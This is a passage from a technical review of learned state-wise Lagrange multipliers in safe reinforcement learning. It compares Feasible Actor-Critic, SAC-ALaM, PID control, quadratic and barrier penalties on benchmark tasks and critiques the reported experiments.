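| Multiplier learning rate | Seo, three values; *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* |
| Initial bias | Seo, four values |
| Regression target | Zhang and colleagues |
| Quadratic penalty | None |
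| Updates only every m steps | None |
| Late start of multiplier training | None |
| Cap on the multiplier, by clipping or a sigmoid | None |
| Softplus instead of a linear output | None |
| Division of the policy's loss by 1 + λ | None |

Ma and colleagues report no runs without delayed updates or a late start, and Zhang and colleagues use the same update interval and the same cap on penalty strength in all reported runs.

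A good test of delayed updates would need two controls that update the multiplier at every step. One would use the same learning rate as the delayed version. The other would divide that rate by the update interval, so that the multiplier moves as slowly as it does with the delay. Without the second control, it would be unclear whether an improvement came from the slower multiplier or from the time the policy gets to respond between updates.

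A test of a multiplier cap would have to include both infeasible states and feasible states with large correct multipliers. On a task where all correct multipliers are small, any generous cap would look harmless.

### Feasible Actor-Critic against algorithms with an average constraint

Ma and colleagues compared Feasible Actor-Critic with three algorithms that limit only the average cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each use a single multiplier. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) searches for policy steps that keep the average cost within the limit, without a learned multiplier. The next table shows the return and speed of three simulated robots with a speed limit of 1.5, averaged over five seeds at the last iteration.

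| Robot | Feasible Actor-Critic | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,318 at 1.46 | 1,303 at 1.41 | 967 at 1.43 | 1,180 at 1.63 |
| Walker2d | 1,651 at 1.30 | 979 at 1.32 | 1,483 at 1.67 | 460 at 1.50 |
| Ant | 2,121 at 1.48 | 1,898 at 1.44 | 2,017 at 1.52 | 1,646 at 1.43 |

Feasible Actor-Critic had the highest return on all three robots and kept the average speed within the limit. The state-wise constraint cannot explain the higher return. If every starting state is feasible, a policy that meets the limit at every state also meets it on average, so the state-wise problem allows fewer policies and its best return cannot be higher than that of the average-constrained problem.

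Ma and colleagues state a theorem in the other direction, that the state-wise problem allows at least as much reward. Their proof assumes that minimising a jointly convex function over one variable gives a concave function of the other, but the result is convex. For example, minimising x² + y² over y gives x². The higher returns more likely come from the base algorithm. Feasible Actor-Critic builds on soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, while the other three methods learn only from newly collected data.

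The next table covers the obstacle tasks. Its final column shows how many of the 100 test episodes had a rate of dangerous actions above the 10% limit.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Dangerous actions | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Point-Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
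| Point-Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car-Goal | Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| Car-Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car-Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

The gaps in the last column are too large to be due to chance, since a count near 50 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 10. But a lower average rate may explain much of them. Suppose the rate in Car-Goal has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across episodes under both methods. Then about 47 episodes in 100 would exceed the limit under PPO-Lagrangian, which averages 9.8%, and about 10 would under Feasible Actor-Critic, which averages 6.1%. The measured counts are 47 and 8. In Point-Button, the same assumption gives expected counts of 64 for PPO-Lagrangian and 11 for Feasible Actor-Critic, while the measured counts are 66 and 3, so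 the multiplier network may have done more there than lower the average.

A single multiplier with a limit of 6% would have been the natural control. It would have shown how many dangerous episodes a simpler algorithm avoids, and how much return it gives up, when it is equally cautious on average.

The results also varied between seeds. In Car-Goal, the dangerous-action rate of Feasible Actor-Critic averaged 6.1% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 9.8% and 1.1 points for PPO-Lagrangian. An oscillating algorithm would produce such a spread because its result depends on where in a swing training stops, but five seeds are too few to be sure.

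### An outside comparison on six tasks

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* comes closer to isolating the effect of the multiplier network, because all its algorithms share the same base algorithm (TD3), a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, and a threshold of 0.1. The researchers did not invent Feasible Actor-Critic, but they were proposing a rival method. The table shows averages over five seeds for Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a multiplier network, and for an algorithm with a single multiplier. The cost columns give the percentage of steps with a cost, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

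| Task | Return, network | Return, single | Final cost, network | Final cost, single | Cost during training, network | Cost during training, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 979 | 897 | 1.07 ± 0.58 | 27.17 ± 14.00 | 1.85 | 8.01 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 214 | 232 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.06 | 2.07 | 9.05 |
| Drone on a circular path | 218 | 241 | 6.33 ± 3.55 | 5.77 ± 2.27 | 11.92 | 12.18 |
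| Point robot among hazards | 9.66 | 12.28 | 1.84 ± 0.88 | 2.47 ± 0.41 | 3.97 | 4.31 |
| Arm pushing a cube | 0.92 | 0.77 | 3.48 ± 2.55 | 6.28 ± 4.44 | 4.28 | 10.37 |
| Driving in traffic | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 1.85 ± 0.98 | 1.30 | 2.33 |

In these runs, the multiplier network had a lower cost during training than a single multiplier on all six tasks and a lower final cost on five. The confidence intervals for final cost overlap on all but the speed-limit and driving tasks. The network's return was lower on four tasks, most clearly with the point robot, where it was about a fifth lower.

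Part of the network's advantage may come from the settings. *SafeRL-Kit* lists a learning rate of 0.00001 for both kinds of multiplier and starts the single multiplier at 0. If Adam trains a single multiplier at that rate, it can rise by at most 0.00001 per update, or 5 over the 500,000 steps of the speed-limit task. The network starts at about 0.7 and, by the earlier estimate for 256 hidden units, can rise by up to 0.0026 per update. Even with one update every 12 steps, that is about 20 times as fast per training step. The single multiplier may therefore have ended with a cost rate of 27% because it was still too low when training stopped.

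The paper also tested its own method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, without the stage that corrects the policy's actions. This leaves a policy trained with the fixed penalty of 5 instead of the multiplier network. On the speed-limit task, this policy's final cost rate was 5.05%, nearly five times that of the multiplier network, and its return was slightly higher (1,016 against 979).

On the drone task, the fixed penalty did better than the network, with a higher return (242 against 218) and a lower cost rate. The paper lists the fixed penalty's cost rate as 0.49%, but the rates in that table seem to use a different scale, because those for the full method and an unconstrained policy are half of those in the main comparison. On the main scale, the fixed penalty's rate would be about 1%, against 6.33% for the network.

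Later papers reuse these baselines. For example, *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) compares its algorithm with five methods from the package, including Feasible Actor-Critic. An unsuitable setting in the package can therefore affect several published comparisons.

### Seo's car tasks

Seo compared his PPO-based multiplier network with PPO-Lagrangian and Feasible Actor-Critic on two simulated car tasks. He published curves and descriptions but no final numbers or seed count.

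In Car Goal, with a cost limit of zero, all three algorithms reached similar returns. The cost fell steadily under both PPO-based algorithms but fluctuated strongly under Feasible Actor-Critic. According to Seo, the multiplier network had no clear advantage over a single multiplier on this task.

Seo suggests that Feasible Actor-Critic fluctuated because soft actor-critic rewards varied actions, which conflicts with the penalty for unsafe ones. One of his experiments makes this unlikely. When he varied the weight of that reward in Feasible Actor-Critic on Car Goal, the return at 0.001 rose for about 200 epochs and then fell towards zero. He therefore set the weight to 0.00001 for the comparison. The cost still fluctuated, although the reward for varied actions should be negligible at that weight.

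The amount of data per epoch is another possible explanation. Seo lists 2,000 steps per epoch for Feasible Actor-Critic and 30,000 for his own PPO-based algorithm. If he kept those settings and each point on a curve averages the episodes from one epoch, a point covers 2 episodes for Feasible Actor-Critic and 30 for his algorithm. Sampling noise alone would then make the Feasible Actor-Critic curve almost four times as jagged. Feasible Actor-Critic would also have trained on only 2 million steps in total, compared with 30 million for his algorithm.

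Another difference is that Feasible Actor-Critic learns from a cost critic instead of observed costs. Seo lists errors in the critic's estimate among the likely causes of instability. Using a cost critic in his algorithm, or observed costs in Feasible Actor-Critic, would test this.

In Car Button, Seo's looser limit allowed a cost of 300 per episode. His algorithm stayed within the limit from about epoch 100, and its return converged smoothly. PPO-Lagrangian was unstable between epochs 300 and 600 and then recovered. Feasible Actor-Critic learned almost nothing until about epoch 800, after which its return and cost rose together.

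This is the only task on which he reports a steadier run with the multiplier network than with a single multiplier. But his cost limit may have been too loose to test safety. In Ma and colleagues' Point-Button task, which uses a different robot, even CPO took dangerous actions in only 13% of steps. With a cost of 1 for each of those steps, the total is about 130 per 1,000-step episode, less than half of Seo's limit.

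### The 2026 comparison on eight tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on eight tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. The tasks used five kinds of simulated robot and involved moving fast within a speed limit, reaching a target among obstacles, circling inside a boundary, or pressing buttons while avoiding hazards. Each algorithm trained for 4 million steps with five seeds. The baselines included SAC-LagNet, a single multiplier, and versions of two methods for stabilising single multipliers: the PID method of Stooke and colleagues and the quadratic penalty of Dai and colleagues. All of these used soft actor-critic, which removes the mismatch between base algorithms in the 2021 experiments.

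SAC-LagNet and the single multiplier both oscillated strongly. The two stabilisers reduced the oscillation but often lowered the final return. On the button tasks, the single multiplier led to severe violations, and SAC-LagNet became too cautious. SAC-ALaM combined the highest overall return with low cost. These results appear only as curves and one summary plot.

The summary plot averages the last 10% of each run (400,000 steps), which smooths out shorter swings. It then rescales each task so that the best algorithm scores 1 and the worst 0. Costs of 1, 2 and 3 would get the same scores as costs of 1, 50 and 99, so the plot shows which algorithm ranked higher but not by how much, or whether any of them met the limit.

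The paper lists one set of hyperparameters and does not specify which apply to the baselines. If SAC-LagNet updated its multiplier as slowly as SAC-ALaM, its oscillation would be strong evidence that slowing a multiplier network is not enough to stabilize it. If it used the original settings of Feasible Actor-Critic, the comparison would be much weaker evidence about the effects of the quadratic penalty and the regression.

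It is also unclear whether the versions of the PID method and the quadratic penalty used a single multiplier or a network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quadratic penalty of Dai and colleagues does little to stop oscillation in multiplier networks, but their experiments can support this only if the version of the penalty they tested used a network.

Shengbo Eben Li is an author of the 2021 paper on Feasible Actor-Critic and the 2026 paper. This makes a faulty implementation of the baseline less likely, but the authors still had an interest in their new method's success and no stated obligation to tune the old one equally well. The learning-rate analysis on SafeRL-Kit, which comes from outside the group, also supports the oscillation finding. The claim that SAC-ALaM fixes the oscillation comes only from the paper that proposes the method.

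### Maps of the learned multipliers

Zhang and colleagues plotted the multipliers of SAC-ALaM and SAC-LagNet at different positions and robot speeds. In the Goal task, SAC-ALaM gave high multipliers to obstacles and low ones to open ground. As speed increased, the multipliers rose around the obstacles, where a faster robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside them, because a faster robot leaves sooner. SAC-LagNet separated hazards from safe ground poorly and gave almost every position a high multiplier at high speed.

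In the Circle task, SAC-ALaM's map was symmetric for a stationary robot. When the robot moved east, the high values shifted to the right, especially the lower right, where the robot's momentum and its anticlockwise path both carry it towards the boundary. SAC-LagNet's map did not show this dependence on speed.

SAC-LagNet's multipliers are uniformly high, as the calculations for shared weights predict when violations at dangerous states also raise the multipliers at neighbouring safe states. The maps are therefore good evidence that the two networks differ in the expected direction, but weaker evidence that SAC-ALaM's multipliers are accurate, because the paper does not compare them with correct values.

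The map does not match the correct multiplier values inside an obstacle. Every step there has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.1, so no policy can satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier should grow without limit at every speed. The map instead shows smaller values at higher speeds, probably because the multipliers were still growing at rates set by the size of the violation. A robot that needs 20 steps to leave has a cost value of about 18, and one that needs 5 has a cost value of about 4.9, so the faster robot's multiplier grows more slowly. In such states, the map probably reflects how severe the danger is rather than the multiplier at the solution.

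At very high speeds, many positions near an obstacle may be infeasible, in which case a high multiplier would be correct. Without a calculation of the feasible region, it is impossible to tell how much of SAC-LagNet's uniform map is an error.

Seo similarly examined his network on five frames from two test scenarios in Point Goal, and found that the multiplier was low unless the robot was approaching an obstacle. He does not say which initial bias this network had. Under a limit of zero, safe states produce no updates of their own, so if the network started at 20, its multiplier could have fallen in those states only as a side effect of updates for other states.

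The braking-car problem would allow a stricter test, because a formula gives its feasible region exactly. Ma and colleagues checked a policy for this problem at 100 × 100 combinations of distance and speed, but they had trained that policy with an average constraint and a single multiplier. Researchers could use the same grid to measure the share of states a multiplier network correctly classifies as feasible or infeasible.

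## Evidence from single multipliers and from constrained learning outside reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested stabilisers on a single multiplier far more often than on a multiplier network. Others have trained many multipliers on fixed data outside reinforcement learning. Whether a finding from either setting applies to multiplier networks depends largely on how the algorithm obtains the constraint violation. A single multiplier can respond to costs measured over complete episodes, and a supervised learner can calculate each violation directly. A multiplier network usually has only a cost critic's estimate for each state.

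### PID control of one multiplier

Dual ascent responds only to the sum of past violations. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke and colleagues add responses to the present violation and to its trend. Engineers call this combination proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. At iteration k, the program measures the average cost J_k and computes

Δ_k = J_k − d
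I_k = max{0, I_{k−1} + Δ_k}
∂_k = max{0, J_k − J_{k−1}}
λ_k = max{0, K_P Δ_k + K_I I_k + K_D ∂_k}.

The designer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is ordinary dual ascent with learning rate K_I.

The integral term, K_I I_k, keeps the penalty in place after the violation ends. Without it, the policy would settle above the limit, as it does under a quadratic penalty alone.

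The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as a violation appears and lowers it as soon as there is slack. In the speed-limit problem, it multiplies the friction by 1 + K_P, as a quadratic penalty of strength K_P does.

The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is climbing, even if the policy is still within the limit. It is one-sided, so it never slows a fall in cost. If it acted in both directions in the speed-limit problem, it would be equivalent to replacing the policy's learning rate η_x with η_x/(1 + η_x K_D). That slows the approach to the limit, but it also lowers the multiplier learning rate at which oscillation begins. With η_x = 0.01 and K_D = 100, the threshold falls from 0.0025 to 0.00125. Derivative control therefore guards against overshoot as the cost rises toward the limit, but it cannot replace the proportional term.

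Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on simulated robots. For a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, and adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. On another task, they tried a wide range of K_I values with a proportional term. Most of the oscillation became indistinguishable from noise once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1. On four tasks, the proportional term reduced total violations over most of the range of K_I.

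They also made the multiplier depend less on the scale of the reward. They multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, which makes the correct multiplier close to 1. On one task, training then went nearly the same way with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 or 10. A multiplier network could use one such ratio for each batch, and a single cap might then suit several tasks. A separate ratio for each state would be risky, because the cost gradient is close to zero in safe states and the ratio would become enormous.

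### Mixed results in later tests

Other groups have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary single multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In its Car Goal task, PID control lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded rose from 64 to 83. PID control therefore did not help in the worst episodes, which a state-wise constraint is meant to prevent.

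Dai and colleagues included PID control among the baselines for Augmented PPO, their method with a quadratic penalty. PID control had a lower return than the ordinary single multiplier on five of eight tasks. The table shows the average return on the four tasks with hazards, where all three methods had an average cost below the limit of 25.

| Task | Ordinary single multiplier | PID control | Augmented PPO |
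|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 16.2 | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| Car Goal | 28.1 | 15.5 | 28.1 |
| Point Button | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Car Button | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Many of these results are noisy. The 95% confidence interval for Augmented PPO on Point Button, for example, is 8.6 ± 7.3.

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared gradient ascent on a single multiplier with PI control, which has no derivative term. They proposed no method of their own. They trained a simple simulated robot with PPO on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table shows, averaged over six seeds, the best return within the limit and the share of time steps in violation after the cost first came down to the limit.

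| Task | Return, gradient ascent | Return, PI | Violations, gradient ascent | Violations, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | limit never reached | 47.3% | limit never reached |
| Button | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

PI control made the multiplier steadier on all four tasks but reduced violations on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PI control shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains. They tried only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001, and acknowledge this as a limitation.

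That setting explains much of the result. The learning rate for gradient ascent was 0.035, which is 350 times the integral gain of the PI controller. If the cost is 30 above the limit, the integral term needs about 330 epochs, or 6.7 million steps, to raise the multiplier by 1. The proportional term adds only 0.003. On the Goal task, the controller may have been too slow to bring the cost down.

With equal gains, the proportional term contributes only as much as one update of the integral term, so it does little to shorten the delay. For a cost that oscillates regularly with a period of 50 updates, a short calculation gives the delay between the cost's peak and the multiplier's peak. The calculation ignores smoothing, which lengthens the delay.

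| Controller | K_P | K_I | Delay in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual ascent | 0 | any | 12.5 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 11.5 |
| *Saute RL*, Car Goal | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| Stooke and colleagues, button task | 1 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The steadier multipliers in the 2025 study are therefore better evidence for slowing a multiplier down than for proportional control. The violation percentages also favour a slow controller, because they leave out the time before the cost first reaches the limit.

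### Fixed and automatic multipliers

Spoor and colleagues also tested whether updating the multiplier automatically gives worse performance than a well-chosen fixed value. For each task, they trained policies for 10 million steps at 25 fixed multiplier values, with ten seeds per value. They treated the value at which the final cost met the limit as the optimum.

The optimum differed from task to task, and the return fell as the multiplier rose above it. Gradient ascent matched the best fixed value on Circle and Goal, and earned more than it on Button and Push. It starts with almost no penalty, so the policy learns to earn reward first and becomes safe later. A constant penalty makes it cautious from the start. (On Push, the runs had not fully converged.)

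This seems to conflict with Seo's result that a multiplier network worked better from a high starting value. Different cost limits may explain the difference, since Seo used a limit of zero on at least one of his Goal tasks, whereas a limit of 25 per episode leaves room to explore. Neither study shows which starting value is best for a multiplier network under a moderate state-wise limit.

Varying the cost limit showed that return is almost linear in cost on these tasks. If the relation were exactly linear, every policy along the line would be equally good at the correct multiplier, and a slightly different multiplier would push the policy to one end. The robot whose reward increases with its speed has the same problem, and its oscillations never die out without added damping. Such benchmarks may therefore make undamped methods look worse than they would on tasks where the relation between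 return and cost is more curved.

### The quadratic term of Augmented PPO

Augmented PPO combines a single multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Zhang and colleagues later used the same penalty, and the same rule for raising its strength σ, with their multiplier network. Dai and colleagues proved that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions for a large enough finite σ. They also showed that near a solution the constraint violation is roughly (λ* − λ)/σ, where λ* is the correct multiplier, so a larger σ reduces the violation caused by a multiplier that lags behind.

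The move from an average to individual states, however, changes two things that the results of Augmented PPO depend on.

Average and per-state constraints differ in feasibility. An average constraint can hold even if some starting states inevitably lead to a crash, so the multiplier and the penalty strength can stop growing. If the constraint must hold at every state, those crashes leave a residual that never disappears.

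Augmented PPO also estimates the violation differently from a multiplier network. It starts from the average cost measured under the latest policy and adds an estimate of how the next update will change it. A critic that is too high by the same amount everywhere does not change that measurement, but it would shift a multiplier network's estimated violation at every state.

### PI control under delayed updates

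A proportional term in the multiplier and a quadratic term in the policy's loss appear to do the same thing. Stooke and colleagues argued that the proportional term was better because the quadratic penalty adds a curvature term, which can be negative. But their multiplier already includes the proportional part, so their equation contains the same curvature term, written differently.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien made the connection precise in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. For equality constraints, the two methods produce the same sequence of policies if the proportional gain equals the penalty strength and the multipliers start from suitably matched values. For inequalities, the paths differ because the methods apply the floor at zero in different places, but they are stable at the same solutions if every constraint with a zero multiplier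 has slack.

The result holds only if the policy takes one gradient step per multiplier update. With several steps, the PI multiplier stays fixed after the first one, while a quadratic penalty still changes with the constraint violation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit penalty in that case.

This matters for multiplier networks, which often train with delayed updates. In the speed-limit problem with a policy learning rate of 0.01 and a slow integral term, the swings grow if the proportional gain exceeds (2 − φ)/φ, where φ is the fraction of the distance to its best response that the policy covers between multiplier updates.

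| Policy steps per multiplier update | φ | Largest stable K_P | Largest stable quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 199 | 199 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 17 | 199 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 1.3 | 199 |

Zhang and colleagues update their network every 200 steps and allow a penalty strength of up to 5. If they had put a proportional term of that strength into a multiplier that stays fixed for 200 steps, the policy in this example would have overshot further at each update, until the floor at zero limited the swings. Their choice to put the term in the policy's loss therefore matters for stability as well as convenience.

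### A barrier in place of the multiplier

Some researchers avoid the lag by dropping the learned multiplier. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, argue that multipliers show "hysteresis", meaning they cannot jump to the right value when a violation occurs. They cite earlier work for this and do not measure the delay. They also draw the Lagrangian penalty as zero whenever the constraint holds, which is true only while the multiplier is zero. After a violation, the multiplier stays positive for some time.

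Their method adds a barrier to the policy's loss, a penalty that rises as the policy approaches the limit. With a constant τ, the barrier has the same effect on the policy as a multiplier of

1/(τ × slack), up to a maximum of τ.

This implied multiplier has no memory, so it cannot lag or wind up, but the policy never reaches the constraint limit. In the speed-limit problem with τ = 10, the robot settles at a speed of about 0.91 instead of 1.

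On four tasks with a speed limit, the barrier method had a more consistent cost and a higher reward than TRPO with a single multiplier. On HalfCheetah, with a cost limit of 450, its cost was 432 ± 16, against 515 ± 294 for the multiplier. However, the barrier method also includes a bonus for exploring near the limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the barrier. The paper also claims that the method's advantage in total violations grows without bound as training continues. This cannot be true against a multiplier that converges after a finite total violation, unless the total counts slack (cost below the limit) as negative violation.

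A barrier at every state would work badly with a strict threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the slack cannot exceed 0.1, so even a perfectly safe state has an implied multiplier of at least 10/τ, when the correct value is 0. For τ = 10, that minimum is 1. Raising τ to 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the multiplier then rises from 0.1 to 100 within a slack range of only 0.1, so a critic error of 0.1 could move it from one extreme to the other.

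### What PID control would need at every state

A state-wise version of the rule would set

λ(s) = max{0, K_P g(s) + K_I I(s) + K_D ∂(s)},

where I(s) is the sum of past violations at s and ∂(s) is the latest increase in the violation there.

The proportional term needs no extra storage, because the cost critic can estimate g(s) for any state in the batch. If the term is recomputed at every policy step, it is the same as the quadratic penalty.

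The integral is the hard part. A running sum attached to each stored step in the replay buffer would rarely be updated. With the settings of Zhang and colleagues (a buffer of two million steps, batches of 256 and a multiplier update every 200 steps), each stored step would appear in about 1.3 multiplier batches before it left the buffer, assuming one batch per update and one gradient step per step of experience. Updating the sum for one state would also leave the sums for neighbouring states unchanged. The integral therefore has to be a function that generalises between states, and a multiplier network trained by dual ascent is already such a function.

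PI control therefore does not correct the errors that come from shared weights. In the two-state example, where an infeasible state A is next to a safe state B, 10,000 updates raise the network's output to 60 at A and 30 at B. With K_P = 3, the proportional term changes these to 66 and 27, although the penalty at B should be 0.

The derivative compares the cost critic's current estimate for a state with the estimate from an older copy of the critic. The older estimate takes little computation, but the difference between the two is unreliable because a critic that is still learning changes its estimates even if the policy stays the same. The derivative term would include that change as if it were a trend in the policy's behaviour.

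Noise causes a further problem because the term counts only the positive part of the difference, so random errors that average to zero still raise the average penalty. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, K_P and K_D are both 1, and a safe state has the greatest slack that a threshold of 0.1 permits, the state keeps an average penalty of about 0.15. For a single multiplier, averaging over many episodes reduces this noise, and Stooke and colleagues also smoothed the proportional and derivative terms. Smoothing at every state would require storing another function.

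### Many multipliers with fixed data

Classification problems can have a separate constraint for every data point, which makes them more like state-wise safety problems than problems with a constraint on average cost are. In the experiment by Sohrabi and colleagues with 70 constraints, their own method, νPI, was the only one tested that found the correct multipliers. Adam and gradient ascent both failed. νPI is a PI controller whose proportional term uses a running average of the violations, and each constraint had its own stored integral.

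This is good evidence that proportional control can work for many constraints at once. But every update in that experiment could use the violation at all 70 points, and the points never changed. The experiment also used a single data set for which the correct multipliers were known, so the multipliers could be checked in a way that is seldom possible in safe reinforcement learning.

Sohrabi and colleagues also show that νPI includes common momentum methods as special cases, and explain why the momentum that helps ordinary training can make multipliers overshoot more. Adam's running average of gradients is a form of momentum, so a simple experiment would be to turn off that average for the multiplier network while keeping Adam's rescaling.

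Another remedy they discuss is to reset a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint has slack. This did poorly on the classification problem, where the constraints that matter sit exactly at their limits, so small fluctuations trigger resets. Estimates from a cost critic would trigger them more often. Resetting a multiplier network's output at one state would require training the network towards zero there, which would also lower the multipliers at neighbouring states.

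Boero and colleagues give a reason to cap multipliers that concerns performance on new data rather than oscillation. They study models that satisfy their constraints on a finite sample. The guarantee on how well such a model does on new data weakens when the correct multipliers are very large, because those belong to influential points that a sample is likely to miss. They prove that capping the multipliers at B is equivalent to letting the model relax each constraint with a penalty of B per unit of relaxation. This penalty encourages the model to relax only a few constraints.

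The same interpretation explains a capped multiplier at an infeasible state, since the remaining violation is a relaxation of the constraint for which the policy is penalized. But the guarantee assumes that the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and the samples in a replay buffer are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. In the paper's experiment on a classification task for language-model coding workflows, training with a constraint on every point reduced the largest losses and made performance more even across the data sources.

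### Learned multiplier models

Some problems outside reinforcement learning have too many constraints to store a multiplier for each. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) trains a network to predict the solutions of optimisation problems, and uses one multiplier for each type of constraint, shared by all training examples. This corresponds to using a single multiplier for all states in reinforcement learning, so an example that needs a larger penalty than the others does not get one.

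Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*, propose something much closer to a multiplier network. They describe each constraint by a list of features and train a model that maps the features to a multiplier. Their examples include fairness in search rankings, with one constraint per query, and fairness to groups defined by several attributes at once.

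A multiplier model lets constraints share what training learns about them. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, many of them small, but a model with one weight per attribute plus a constant has only 11 parameters. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the method comes close to satisfying the constraints and generalises, but only under assumptions about how flexible the multiplier model is.

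A small example shows why they need such assumptions. Suppose a classifier must have an error rate of at most 10% on each of four equally large groups, and its actual error rates are as follows.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 15% | 5% |
| Older | 5% | 15% |

Suppose a multiplier model adds a constant, a weight for women and a weight for younger people. Gradient ascent changes each weight in proportion to the sum of the violations in the groups it covers. The violations add up to zero over all four groups, over the two groups of women, and over the two younger groups. If all the multipliers are positive, no weight changes, although two groups are well over the limit. A fourth weight, for younger women only, would change because the violation for that group is not zero.

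A multiplier network for safe reinforcement learning has far more weights, but the same thing can happen if its features do not separate dangerous states from safe ones that look alike. But a model flexible enough to treat every constraint separately loses the benefit of sharing across constraints, so it gives no useful penalty in states the policy has never visited.

### Differences that limit the comparison

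The table sets out how the program obtains violations in these cases, and how many multipliers it learns.

| Problem | Source of the violation | Effect of training on the data | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost limit with PPO | Costs measured in episodes | New data after each round of updates | One number |
| Classification with a constraint on every point | Direct calculation | None | One number per point |
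| Fairness across many groups | Direct calculation | None | A model of the constraint's features |
| Safety at every state with a replay buffer | Cost critic | The policy changes which states enter the buffer | A network of the state |

When the training data is fixed, a model can't avoid the data point a constraint applies to, so the constraint's multiplier keeps receiving correct updates. In reinforcement learning, a policy that learns to avoid a hazard stops collecting data about it, and the multiplier network may then forget the penalty. Success with fixed data therefore doesn't show whether a method prevents this forgetting.

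Calculating violations directly also removes one source of delay. When a classifier improves on a data point, the next multiplier update can use the improved value, whereas a cost critic may take thousands of updates to reflect an improved policy. A proportional term that acts on the critic's old estimate can cause oscillations of its own, so gains that work well with exact violations are likely to be too high for a multiplier network with a slow critic.

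Finally, when the data are fixed, training the model for longer between multiplier updates requires only more computing time. In reinforcement learning, more policy steps on the same buffer take the policy further from the behaviour that produced the data, so the cost estimates for its new actions rest on less evidence. Training for longer between multiplier updates brings the method closer to its theory, but it can also make the violation estimates worse.
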